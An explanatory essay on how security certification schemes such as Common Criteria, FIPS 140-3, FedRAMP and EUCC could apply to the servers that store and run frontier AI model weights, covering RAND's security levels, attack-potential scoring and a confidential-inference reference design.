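# Security Certification of the Platforms That Store and Run Frontier AI Model Weights

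## What would a certificate for a weight-hosting platform certify?

In security certification, someone other than a system's maker examines the system against written requirements and records the result. Governments and banks have relied on it for decades when buying smart cards, operating systems and encryption devices. AI companies may need it for the weights of their most capable models and the machines that store and run them. To judge whether a certificate would give anyone good reason to trust such a machine against a large state's intelligence service, we first need to know what the certificate would cover.

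### Weights, and what a thief gets

A large language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the constants in that series, which are called weights. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained network, with its architecture and weights) from the larger system a developer builds with it. The system includes user accounts, content filters and usage monitoring, so anyone who copies the weight files gets the model without these.

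Running the copy also costs far less than training the model did. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At the time, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

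The size of frontier models helps the defender because it slows theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying that much data takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, about 44 hours at a hundred megabits per second, and half a year at one megabit per second. This is why RAND's stricter benchmarks call for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them very useful and almost no burden to legitimate users, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling.

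Misuse through the public interface is a different problem, as an incident at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to the company's models. They used models outside their assigned work, but nobody took weights. Access remained possible for several weeks, and for roughly two of those it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day.

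Once a copy of the weights has been stolen, no security fix can undo the theft. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting AI data centres, points out in the talk *Security* that thieves can also remove the safety training the developer added before release. An attacker can also try a slower method, training an imitation on a model's answers. A certified platform would do little to prevent this, because each question looks like ordinary traffic.

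The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed and publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's and Mistral's, and both were leaked by people outside the company who already had copies. The public record is weak evidence of how often theft happens, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

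### The machine, part by part

The weights are stored as encrypted files on disks. A key manager, which is a server or sealed device, holds the decryption keys and releases them under set rules. When someone starts the model, the host processor (the general-purpose chip that runs the operating system) fetches the files. In an ordinary installation, it decrypts them in its own memory and copies them to the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. A frontier model is too large for one accelerator's memory, so the weights are split across many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results over chip-to-chip links. Prompts come in and answers go out at the network edge.

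The management controller and the firmware are easy to forget. The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board that technicians use to restart, repair and update the machine remotely, even when the host processor is off. Firmware is the built-in software that starts before the operating system, and everything that runs later depends on it. Nearly every chip named so far runs firmware, and an attacker who can replace it may not need to break any encryption.

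Encryption can protect the weights on disk and on the network, but it can't usefully protect them during computation, because accelerators multiply unencrypted numbers and methods for computing on encrypted ones are far too slow for models of this size. Whenever a frontier model is answering questions, a complete readable copy of it is therefore in the accelerators' memory. Confidential computing, in which hardware shuts the machine's own operator out of a protected area, can prevent the host's operating system and administrators from reading the weights, but the readable copy is still in memory, protected by a barrier that the chip maker built.

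The trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure would break a security claim. For the claim "nobody can copy the weights from this machine", a disk can be outside the base because a stolen disk yields only encrypted data. The key manager, the accelerator and their firmware are inside it, as is the management controller if it can rewrite that firmware. A certificate that leaves out any of these parts covers a narrower claim.

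Specialists agree more than usual on which fixes to pursue. Confidential computing was one of only two points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed, though in mid-2024 RAND called it nascent and not ready for production. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank possible work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on auditing and red-teaming could enlarge Irregular's market. It does not list the two hardware items as conflicts.

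### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

A platform's security can only be judged against a specified attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs to thwart the matching class of attacker. Each class also has the abilities of the classes below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Benchmark measures that touch the platform |
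|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts (OC2) | All keys in a key management system; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Dedicated devices for weights; interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, able to run over 100 a year (OC4) | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
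| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5) | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

To decide which measures belong at each security level, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to extortion and armed break-in. Experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company. RAND then assigned defences against each vector to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can defend itself well against criminals without ever having considered these eight.

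The scores are rough, and RAND describes them as a centre of mass of expert opinion. Experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, where the stakes are highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions are also more cautious at the highest level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later essay by Nevo, the RAND work's lead author, maintains that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states.

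A platform certificate could not cover every attack vector on the list. Bribery and a military takeover of the building would fall outside its scope. So would a forgotten second copy of the weights. RAND notes that weights remain open to theft if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, however good the main system is.

### Protection and the grounds for believing in it

The most recent published judgement of the companies' security dates from 4 December 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and that Reuters could not verify the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same report as placing both companies simply below SL3. The mid-2026 essay *Closing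 the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures nearer to SL4, and its evidence for those measures was Anthropic's own risk report. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

These estimates are roughly consistent, and SL3 is probably about right. If so, neither company can yet count on stopping even the routine operations of a capable state. But the estimates rest on unnamed sources, a company's account of itself, and an informed guess. None is backed by a published examination by an outsider who had access to the machines.

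Assurance is missing there. Protection is what a system does, such as encrypting a disk or refusing a wrong password, and assurance is the grounds for believing that it does so, including when someone competent attacks it. For example, in 2006 the maintainers of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some code from their copy of an encryption library. For almost two years the library went on producing keys of the full advertised length, but for any one key size and type of machine it could produce fewer than 33,000 different keys, so an attacker could try them all. Someone comparing feature lists would have found the protection in place, and would have had to examine the key generator itself to discover that it was worthless.

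RAND's benchmarks are mostly protections, but some are assurance measures, such as hiring teams to try to steal the weights. The Common Criteria instead grade assurance separately, on a scale from EAL1 to EAL7. RAND states that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so for now a claim to have reached SL4 is only the company's own.

### Five things that go by the name of certification

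A company that says its platform is "certified" may mean any of five things, which buyers and regulators easily confuse. Rules for AI data centres already draw on more than one of them. For example, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites both FIPS 140-3 and the FedRAMP control baseline.

Product evaluation under the Common Criteria has the narrowest scope and goes deepest. The vendor writes down what the product protects and against whom. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that document and tries to break the product's security. A national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate for one version in one configuration. If an operating system vendor claimed that one partition cannot read another's memory, the certificate would support that claim, which would matter for weights held in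 such a partition. The certificate would not cover an accelerator that the vendor had left outside the evaluation's scope.

FIPS 140-3 covers only cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and protect keys. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the American standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate the results at one of four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection, while the upper levels require the module to respond to tampering. Validation means that the tested module uses approved algorithms and manages its keys as the standard requires. It does not cover what happens to the weights after the module releases a key and another chip decrypts them.

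FedRAMP, the American government's programme for cloud services, covers a whole running system. An independent assessor checks the service against a baseline of controls, about 400 at the High level, covering staff and procedures as well as technology. A federal official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense has its own impact levels for cloud services, up to level 6 for information classified as Secret. Both schemes exist to protect the government's data, and the sensitivity of that data determines the required level. A service could therefore earn a High authorisation without anyone considering the consequences of losing the provider's own weights. RAND does include FedRAMP High in its SL4 benchmark, as one of dozens of items.

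ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits examine how a company manages security. For ISO 27001, an accredited auditor checks that the company identifies its security risks, assigns people to deal with them and reviews the results. For SOC 2, an accounting firm reports on whether the company's controls are suitably designed and, in the fuller variant, whether they worked over a period of months. The company largely sets the scope of both audits and may leave out the servers that hold the weights. If it includes them, the weights' owner gets useful evidence, for example that the company removes the access rights of employees who leave. Neither auditor checks whether a skilled attacker could get past the accelerator's firmware.

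Accountants call a SOC 2 report an attestation, but the word means something else in hardware security. There, a chip computes a short fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software on its machine, then signs the list with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. Another computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones, without a person examining anything. Provided that nobody has extracted the signing key, the result shows that a particular machine is running particular code at that moment, but not whether the code has vulnerabilities.

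Attestation and product evaluation are therefore both necessary. A laboratory examines one version of a product, usually months before anyone deploys it, and cannot know what a given server is running today, which attestation can show. Suppose a key manager keeps the key to a model's weights in a validated cryptographic module and releases it only to machines whose fingerprints match versions that a laboratory has evaluated. The laboratory's findings then apply to the machine that holds the decrypted weights. If no laboratory has evaluated the accelerator's firmware, the key manager can still check its fingerprint, but a match shows only that the machine is running the firmware its operator expected.

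## How does a Common Criteria evaluation work, and what do its levels add?

Before a Common Criteria evaluation starts, the vendor writes a document that specifies which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, how deeply it will examine them and how strong an attacker its testers will imitate. These three choices determine how much the laboratory's findings show about the product's security.

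### From security target to certificate

Suppose a vendor wants a certificate for a key manager, sold as a sealed box that serves only approved machines. The vendor first writes the security target. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024), a course from an evaluation laboratory, lists its contents. The vendor names the product (the target of evaluation) and draws a boundary around the parts that the laboratory will examine. The vendor then describes the threats, the assumptions about how customers will use the product, and the security objectives for the product and for its surroundings. Finally, the vendor chooses requirements, mostly from the standard's catalogues. Functional requirements cover what the product must do, and assurance requirements cover how the laboratory must check it.

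For the key manager, one threat might be an outsider on the network who poses as an approved machine. The vendor might assume the device is in a locked room and that its administrators are honest. The laboratory checks that the assumptions are consistent with the rest of the document, but it does not test what happens when they are false. A buyer who worries about bribed administrators should therefore read the assumptions before the level on the certificate.

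Persson calls the choice of boundary a pragmatic decision. The boundary has to include the security functions, but the vendor also has to be able to supply the evidence, including source code. A vendor who buys firmware from another company and cannot get its source code therefore has a reason to leave the firmware outside the boundary.

The evaluators begin with the security target, because every later check depends on it. They then read the design documents and manuals, and examine how the vendor develops and delivers the product, which requires records, such as visitor logs, as well as written procedures. Next they test the product, and finally they use everything they have learned to attack it. Apart from the security target, the documents can be in almost any format, and Persson advises vendors to use what they already have and add only what is missing.

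Evaluators report any problems they find, and the vendor can correct the product or the documents and try again. The laboratory then sends a technical report with its verdicts to the national certification body for review. Lists of certificates show the products that passed, so a buyer cannot tell from them how many vendors gave up.

Certificates specify the exact version of a product. One entry in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable index of almost 7,000 records, is for release 24.2R2 of the operating system on one series of Juniper network switches. Another is for one configuration of a French identity-document application and includes the build's code number. The next release of either product would not be certified until someone extended the old certificate or issued a new one.

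### What each level adds

Common Criteria (2022), the edition laboratories now apply, defines seven packages of assurance requirements, EAL1 to EAL7. Each level includes every requirement of the level below, or a stricter version of it. In the table, "source code" also covers a chip's design files, and the last column gives the strongest attacker the product must resist.

| Level | Design evidence | Source code | Testing | Vulnerability analysis |
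|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of the interfaces | None | Laboratory tests the product against the description | Search of public sources; Basic attacker |
| EAL2 | Basic design and security architecture | None | Vendor also tests; laboratory repeats a sample | Analysis of the design documents; Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller account of the subsystems | None | Vendor shows that the tests cover all interfaces and subsystems | As EAL2; Basic |
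| EAL4 | Complete interface specification; design down to modules | Vendor supplies it for all security functions; laboratory studies part | As EAL3 | Focused search; Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal specification and design; well-structured internals | As EAL4 | Tests reach individual modules | Methodical search; Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies; internals as simple as possible | Complete mapping between design and code | More rigorous coverage, with attention to the order of tests | Advanced methodical search; High |
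| EAL7 | Formal interface specification and high-level design added | As EAL6 | Tests reach the code; laboratory repeats all vendor tests | As EAL6; High |

The biggest practical step is at EAL4, the first level at which evaluators see source code. At EAL3, they would have no code to check for a flaw like the one in Debian's key generator. From EAL5 upwards, the vendor must also give the product well-structured internals, which at EAL6 must be as simple as possible. This is why Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a vendor can probably afford to add to an existing product line. Vendors of products at EAL5 or above have usually aimed for that level since they began the design.

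Vendors may add requirements to a level but may not drop any. Certificates mark additions with a plus sign, but the additions vary widely. *Current certifications*, a list from the certification body Combitech, includes a pair of Kyocera printers at EAL2 with an added requirement for procedures to fix reported flaws. Smart-card vendors often start from EAL4 and add AVA_VAN.5, the strictest vulnerability analysis in the standard. Their evaluators look for stronger attacks than an ordinary EAL5 evaluation would, even though the certificate shows a lower level. For a machine that has to withstand attacks by a state, the AVA_VAN component is a better guide than the EAL.

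### Where formal models come in

The standard uses three styles of description. An informal description is ordinary prose with defined terms. A semi-formal one uses a restricted notation in which every expression has a fixed meaning. A formal one also has rules of inference, so a mathematician or a proof-checking program can derive consequences from it.

EAL6 is the first level to require formal work. The vendor must write a formal model of selected security policies. For the key manager, one policy might be that it releases keys only to approved machines. EAL7 adds a formal specification of the interfaces and a formal high-level design, and the vendor must show formally that the two correspond. The more detailed module-level design remains semi-formal.

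Neither level requires a proof about the code. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved properties of its code, points out that EAL7 requires only an informal mapping from design to implementation. The team has an interest in the comparison, but the standard's tables support it, since the source-code requirement is the same at EAL7 as at EAL6. An EAL7 vendor can therefore have a sound proof about the design while the code still contains a programming mistake. The laboratory looks for such mistakes by reading, testing and attacking, as it does at lower levels.

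Common Criteria also restricts the practical use of EAL7 to products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis, and the vulnerability analysis is no stricter than at EAL6. The final draft of ISO's new evaluation methodology, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), lists no evaluator steps for four requirements that only EAL7 uses, including the formal design and the repetition of all vendor tests. National schemes have to supply those steps themselves, so two EAL7 certificates from different countries may be harder to compare than two at EAL4.

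### Scoring an attack

"Basic" and "High" in the table refer to attack potential, a score for how much an attack requires of the attacker. Evaluators give points on five factors and add them up, using the method in an annex to the laboratories' handbook, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | 0 for a day or less, 4 for up to a month, 10 for up to three months, 17 for up to six, 19 for longer |
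| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke |

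An attack that scores 9 or less needs only Basic attack potential. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19) and High (20 to 24), and a score of 25 or more is "beyond High". If a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and the evaluators find a working attack that scores 24 or less, the product fails.

An attack on the key manager might need one expert (6 points), two months (7), documents the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), specialised equipment (4) and easy access to the device (1). It would score 21, so a product with this flaw could pass AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5. Another attack might need experts in several fields (8) and seven months (19), but only public documents, ordinary equipment and a device the attackers have bought, which add no points. It would score 27, so the product could pass AVA_VAN.5 even if the evaluators knew of the attack. The methodology's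 term for such a flaw is "residual vulnerability".

An AVA_VAN.5 certificate therefore means only that competent evaluators, with the design and source code, found no way to defeat the security functions for 24 points or less in the stated surroundings. That is a serious test, and few products attempt it. But the five factors can add up to 57 points, and everything from 25 to 57 falls into one band. An intelligence service can pay experts in several fields for seven months, and it may also have stolen the vendor's most closely held design documents. An attack that needs those documents (11 points), experts in several fields (8) and bespoke equipment (7) scores 26 even if it takes only a day. Much of the difference between a well-funded criminal group and a large state falls within this top band. A buyer cannot learn from the certificate whether the lowest-scoring remaining attack would score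 25 points or 50.

The scores are also approximate. According to the methodology, nobody has proved the values mathematically, and they may need adjusting for particular technologies. Evaluators often estimate what the full attack would take instead of carrying it out. They rate flaws one at a time, although several flaws together may make an attack easier than any single score suggests. They do not consider weaknesses in the encryption algorithms themselves. They also do not score an attacker's motivation, which is considered earlier, when someone decides which level a product should aim for.

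The result of an evaluation can depend on how the product is guarded and operated. If an attack needs two weeks of undisturbed access and guards inspect the machine more often than that, evaluators may treat the attack as impossible. They may do the same if an attack on a key takes two weeks and the vendor's instructions require a new key every week. Both are real defences that a data centre can provide, but the result doesn't apply to a customer who omits them, even if the hardware and code are identical to those tested.

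For sealed hardware, European certification bodies use an adapted version of the method. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* separates attacks on the enclosure from attacks on the circuit boards inside it and on the interior of the chips, where the tools must be far more precise. It also distinguishes between finding an attack and repeating it, which the general method no longer does. This distinction is useful to an owner of thousands of identical machines, because an attack that took a year to develop may take an afternoon to repeat on a second machine.

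### How certificates combine

Few vendors make every part of a product themselves. A key manager, for example, might consist of one company's software running on another company's security chip. If the chip already has a certificate, composite evaluation lets the laboratory evaluating the key manager reuse the earlier work instead of examining the chip again. One application in the sec-certs index, certified at EAL5+ in May 2026, runs on a named smart-card platform, and the certificate's title includes both.

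To reuse the chip's evaluation, the laboratory needs the chip's certificate, its user guidance, a report that the chip's evaluators wrote for this purpose, and the certification body's report. It uses these to check that the two security targets agree, that the software follows the chip's guidance, and that the vendor has combined the right versions. It then tests and attacks the assembled product.

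For this to work, the chip's certificate has to cover what the software relies on. If the software relies on the chip to resist someone who opens the box, the chip's security target has to include that attack. If the chip's evaluators assumed that software would never switch on a debugging function, the software must not switch it on. The chip's evaluation must also have been at least as deep as the one claimed for the whole product, since the second laboratory does not look inside the chip. The chip maker has to cooperate too, because some of these reports are confidential.

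Common Criteria includes another method, composed assurance packages, for cases where the maker of the underlying part shares less design information. The laboratory evaluates two certified products together, concentrating on the interface between them. Evaluators cannot search for vulnerabilities as thoroughly with less information, so even the highest of the three packages covers attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic. Two products that each withstood every attack up to 24 points can therefore form a combination with tested resistance only up to 13.

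A customer can also install certified software on certified hardware without having the combination evaluated. Both certificates are valid, but there is no formal assurance about how the products affect each other. This mistake is easy to make with a machine assembled from many companies' parts, because every item on the purchase list can have a certificate. The 2022 edition offers a partial alternative, in which a laboratory evaluates one large product but examines some parts more deeply than others. The vendor must then supply evidence for the whole product.

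### Two routes to a certificate

A vendor can choose the requirements and an EAL itself, as described so far, or start from a protection profile, which is a set of requirements for a type of product, such as network switches. Vendors, laboratories and governments have often written these profiles together. A vendor may also use a profile and an EAL at once. The Combitech list includes the Kyocera printers twice, both times at EAL2 with the same addition, but only one of the entries uses a printer profile.

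Under exact conformance, the security target contains the profile's requirements and adds only options that the profile allows. The National Security Agency runs the American scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which began replacing EAL evaluations with this approach around 2010. NIAP now accepts products only if they are evaluated against profiles it has approved. It objected that EAL results depended too much on the individual vendor and laboratory, so that two firewalls at EAL4 might have had quite different tests. A profile can prescribe the tests, for example how to check that a device rejects a forged certificate. Buyers can then compare products, and a laboratory cannot skip a test because it seems unimportant.

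This approach makes evaluations shallower. Most NIAP-approved profiles call for AVA_VAN.1, in which the evaluator searches for publicly known flaws and tests the product against an attacker with Basic attack potential. The sec-certs index lists the Juniper switch software, which has an American certificate, under EAL1. Exact conformance also prevents a vendor from claiming more than the profile includes, even if the vendor wants the strictest vulnerability analysis. Product types without an approved profile cannot enter the American scheme.

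I would not conclude that the profile route is worse in general.

A fixed list of well-chosen tests may catch more problems in ordinary network equipment than a laboratory working at its own discretion, because most break-ins to such equipment use known flaws and poor configuration. The laboratory's discretion matters more against a state attacker, who will look for flaws that no list includes.

Both routes are moving to a new edition of the standard. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), laboratories could begin most evaluations under the previous edition only until 30 June 2024, but exact-conformance evaluations have until 31 December 2026. Evaluations under the new edition may use old profiles until 31 December 2027. CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, complained in March about having to consult 263 pages of corrections alongside the standard. ISO, which publishes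 the same standard under its own numbers, then issued a newer edition of the methodology in May 2026. The final draft of that edition made the annex on attack potential binding, where previously it had been guidance.

### Recognition across borders

About thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose current text dates from 2014. Members recognise each other's certificates up to EAL2, with or without the additional requirements for fixing flaws. Recognition can extend to requirements from as high as EAL4 if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, which an international group has written and the members have endorsed. The arrangement therefore does not require an American agency to accept a French AVA_VAN.5 result as anything more than EAL2.

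The recognition arrangement binds governments, so an AI company, as a private buyer, can still read the French certification report and rely on it. The limit on recognition does matter when a regulator or government customer requires a recognised certificate, because recognition stops well below the level at which evaluators imitate a strong attacker.

Under an older agreement, a group of European countries went further in recognising one another's certificates, accepting them up to EAL4 generally and up to EAL7 in two technical domains, smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes. The EU has since moved this work into its own scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. EUCC certificates are valid in every member state. The French certificates from 2026 in the sec-certs index are EUCC certificates and run for five years, compared with two for the American one.

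EUCC has two assurance levels, which depend on the vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and so to a Basic attacker. "High" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. A product certified at the "high" level may therefore have been tested only against an Enhanced-Basic attacker, at most 13 points, which is far below "High" on the attack-potential scale. Buyers need to check the AVA_VAN number on the certificate.

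The top two levels of vulnerability analysis are also hard to obtain for new kinds of product. EUCC normally allows AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 only in the two technical domains or under certain approved protection profiles, because laboratories and authorities have agreed on attack methods and how to score them in those areas. Elsewhere, a certification body must justify an exception. A sealed key manager fits into the domain of hardware with security boxes. A server full of accelerators does not obviously fit into either domain, so its vendor would have to argue for an exception or wait for a suitable profile.

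## What happens when the standard is applied to a machine that serves weights?

Suppose an AI company rents a server with eight accelerators in another company's data centre. The server receives encrypted weights, decrypts them and answers queries. The AI company wants a certificate showing that nobody, including the data centre's staff, can copy the weights from the machine. Someone first has to decide which parts the laboratory will examine and what it may assume. Those decisions depend on the route the weights take.

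### The path of the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design for a machine that serves weights. Pattern Labs assesses the security of AI systems, and Anthropic has its own weights to protect. The design relies on an enclave, the protected area used in confidential computing, where the hardware also disables debugging. The weights reach the accelerators in six steps.

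1. The AI company encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one that stays inside the key manager. It puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
2. On the server, a loader program run by the data centre starts the enclave and fetches the files for it.
3. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the enclave's program and signs it together with a new public key that the enclave has just generated. The enclave sends this attestation to the key manager over an encrypted connection, which the loader relays but cannot read.
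4. The key manager checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it recovers the weights' key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, creating the first readable copy on the server.
6. The enclave passes the weights to the accelerators, which hold them in readable form for as long as the model runs.

The enclave's program contains no secrets, so every party can inspect its source code. They also need to know that the program on the server was built from that code. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. Nobody then has to trust whoever did the original build, although a compromised compiler could still go undetected if all the parties use it.

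The last step, loading the weights onto the accelerator, is the hardest to protect, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect it. In the first, the accelerator has its own enclave, a feature of Nvidia's H100 chips. The key manager can then release the key directly to the accelerator, and the host processor only forwards data it cannot read. In the second, the host's enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and passes them through a shared buffer. A flaw in the host processor can expose the weights in the second method but not in the first, so the host processor is part of the second method's trusted computing base.

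The second way is for accelerators that have no enclave or don't use it. Designers extend the host's enclave to the accelerator, either by allowing only the enclave's processor cores to reach the accelerator or by treating a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, as the enclave. The weights then travel from the host to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone able to attach a probe to the connection might record them directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" and mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical effects such as timing or power use.

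### A security target in outline

The security target for this server starts by listing the assets to protect. The main ones are the readable weights and the keys that decrypt them. The hardware's attestation key is another, because whoever steals it can impersonate an approved machine. The firmware and the enclave's program also need protection against changes. A real vendor would probably add customers' prompts and answers, which are omitted here for simplicity.

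Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's operating system and the network. Under the same assumption, the threats and matching requirements might look like this.

| Threat | What the server must do |
|---|---|
| An intruder or data-centre administrator controls the host's operating system and tries to read the weights | Encrypt the enclave's memory, block access from outside, and disable debugging before any key arrives |
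| An attacker installs altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw | Run only signed firmware, refuse older versions, and report correct fingerprints |
| An attacker sends malformed prompts or files to take over the enclave's program | Check all input, and keep the code that reads it away from the keys |
| A hijacked enclave program sends the weights out disguised as answers | Allow output through one channel only, and cap its rate |
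| Someone in the building probes chips or connections | Encrypt data between chips, detect tampering, and erase the keys |
| An attacker finds weights left in memory after a restart | Erase memory before anything else can use it |

The assumptions are that the AI company has left no readable backup elsewhere, the chip maker has kept its attestation keys secret, and guards prevent anyone from spending days alone with the machine. The key manager must also release keys only to approved versions of the enclave's program. If somebody finds a flaw in one version, the company must remove that version's fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

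The key manager's security depends partly on where it runs. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but anyone who hijacks the AI company's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights elsewhere. Running the key manager on the AI company's own machine avoids this problem, but the company then has to build and protect it. The key manager can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 to mean, in effect, that it must run there. This is difficult with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage for a key.

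The list does not include honest data-centre administrators, because confidential computing is supposed to make their honesty unnecessary. If an evaluation assumed they were honest, it would not test the server's main security claim.

For the depth of the examination, the vendor could copy the smart-card industry and choose EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5.

### Three places to draw the boundary

The easiest boundary to evaluate encloses a single accelerator with its memory and firmware, because one company designs most of it and can supply the documents evaluators need. A certificate could support the claims that the host cannot access the chip's memory and that the chip signs correct attestations. If the key manager releases the key directly to the accelerator, those claims cover most of what the AI company needs from the server. They are not enough in the design with two enclaves, because the host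 processor holds the weights unencrypted before they reach the accelerator.

An accelerator certificate would also not cover the links to the other seven accelerators. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic leaves out these links too. The links often let one accelerator read another's memory directly, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to collect the weights from all eight.

A boundary around the whole server adds the host processor, the management controller, the network cards, the internal links and the enclave's program. The certificate could then cover a claim close to the one the AI company wants, that no interface of this machine gives out readable weights. The evidence is difficult to gather because a server contains chips and firmware from many suppliers, and at EAL4 the vendor needs source code for every part that enforces security. If the supplier of the management controller's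 firmware refuses to provide its code, the vendor has to replace the supplier or exclude the part from the boundary, and an attacker may get in through the excluded part. The certificate would still not cover the key manager or other servers that hold parts of the same model.

The certificate could instead cover a whole cluster, including all its machines, switches and storage. This is the only boundary that would let a single certificate cover the claim that nobody can copy the weights from the installation. However, a certificate applies to one exact configuration, and technicians in a large cluster constantly replace and update machines. The testing laboratory could not move the cluster to its own premises, and the owner would be unlikely to let it damage expensive machines in physical attacks. Much of the work would be checking procedures and staff, which programmes like FedRAMP are better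 suited to do. The certificate would still not cover the machines that trained the model or any copies of the weights on them.

The server is probably the best compromise for the certification boundary, because it is the smallest boundary that contains every chip holding readable weights on the machine, however the designer joins the enclaves. A separate certificate could cover the key manager. For a model spread over several servers, the security target could require each server to encrypt its traffic to the others and refuse any outside request to read its memory.

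### What NIAP's platform profile covers

The vendor could use an existing protection profile instead of writing all this itself. The closest match is NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), published as version 2.0 in April. It applies to servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets. It lists graphics processors as typical components and explicitly places a server's management controller inside the boundary. This is close to the whole-server boundary, but it excludes all software above the firmware. NIAP calls that software, which includes operating systems, virtualisation systems and applications, the tenant.

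NIAP gives the platform three responsibilities: keeping its own hardware and firmware intact, being resilient, and providing security services to tenants. Several of the resulting requirements would help protect weights. The server must refuse to run firmware that anyone has changed outside the authorised update process. The threats include an attacker who runs software as a tenant and uses it to try to alter the firmware. The laboratory also connects to the debugging ports and tries every documented command for reading data, to check whether any of them exposes confidential information. A certificate would therefore show that an outsider had checked the firmware and the management controller.

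Certification would show much less about the weights themselves. The enclave's program is tenant software, so the laboratory does not examine how it handles the weights. NIAP also excludes direct attacks by one tenant on another, so evaluators would not try to read the weights from a neighbouring virtual machine. NIAP does list side-channel leakage as a threat, including leakage of information about other tenants, but the only requirement it sets against that threat concerns trusted updates.

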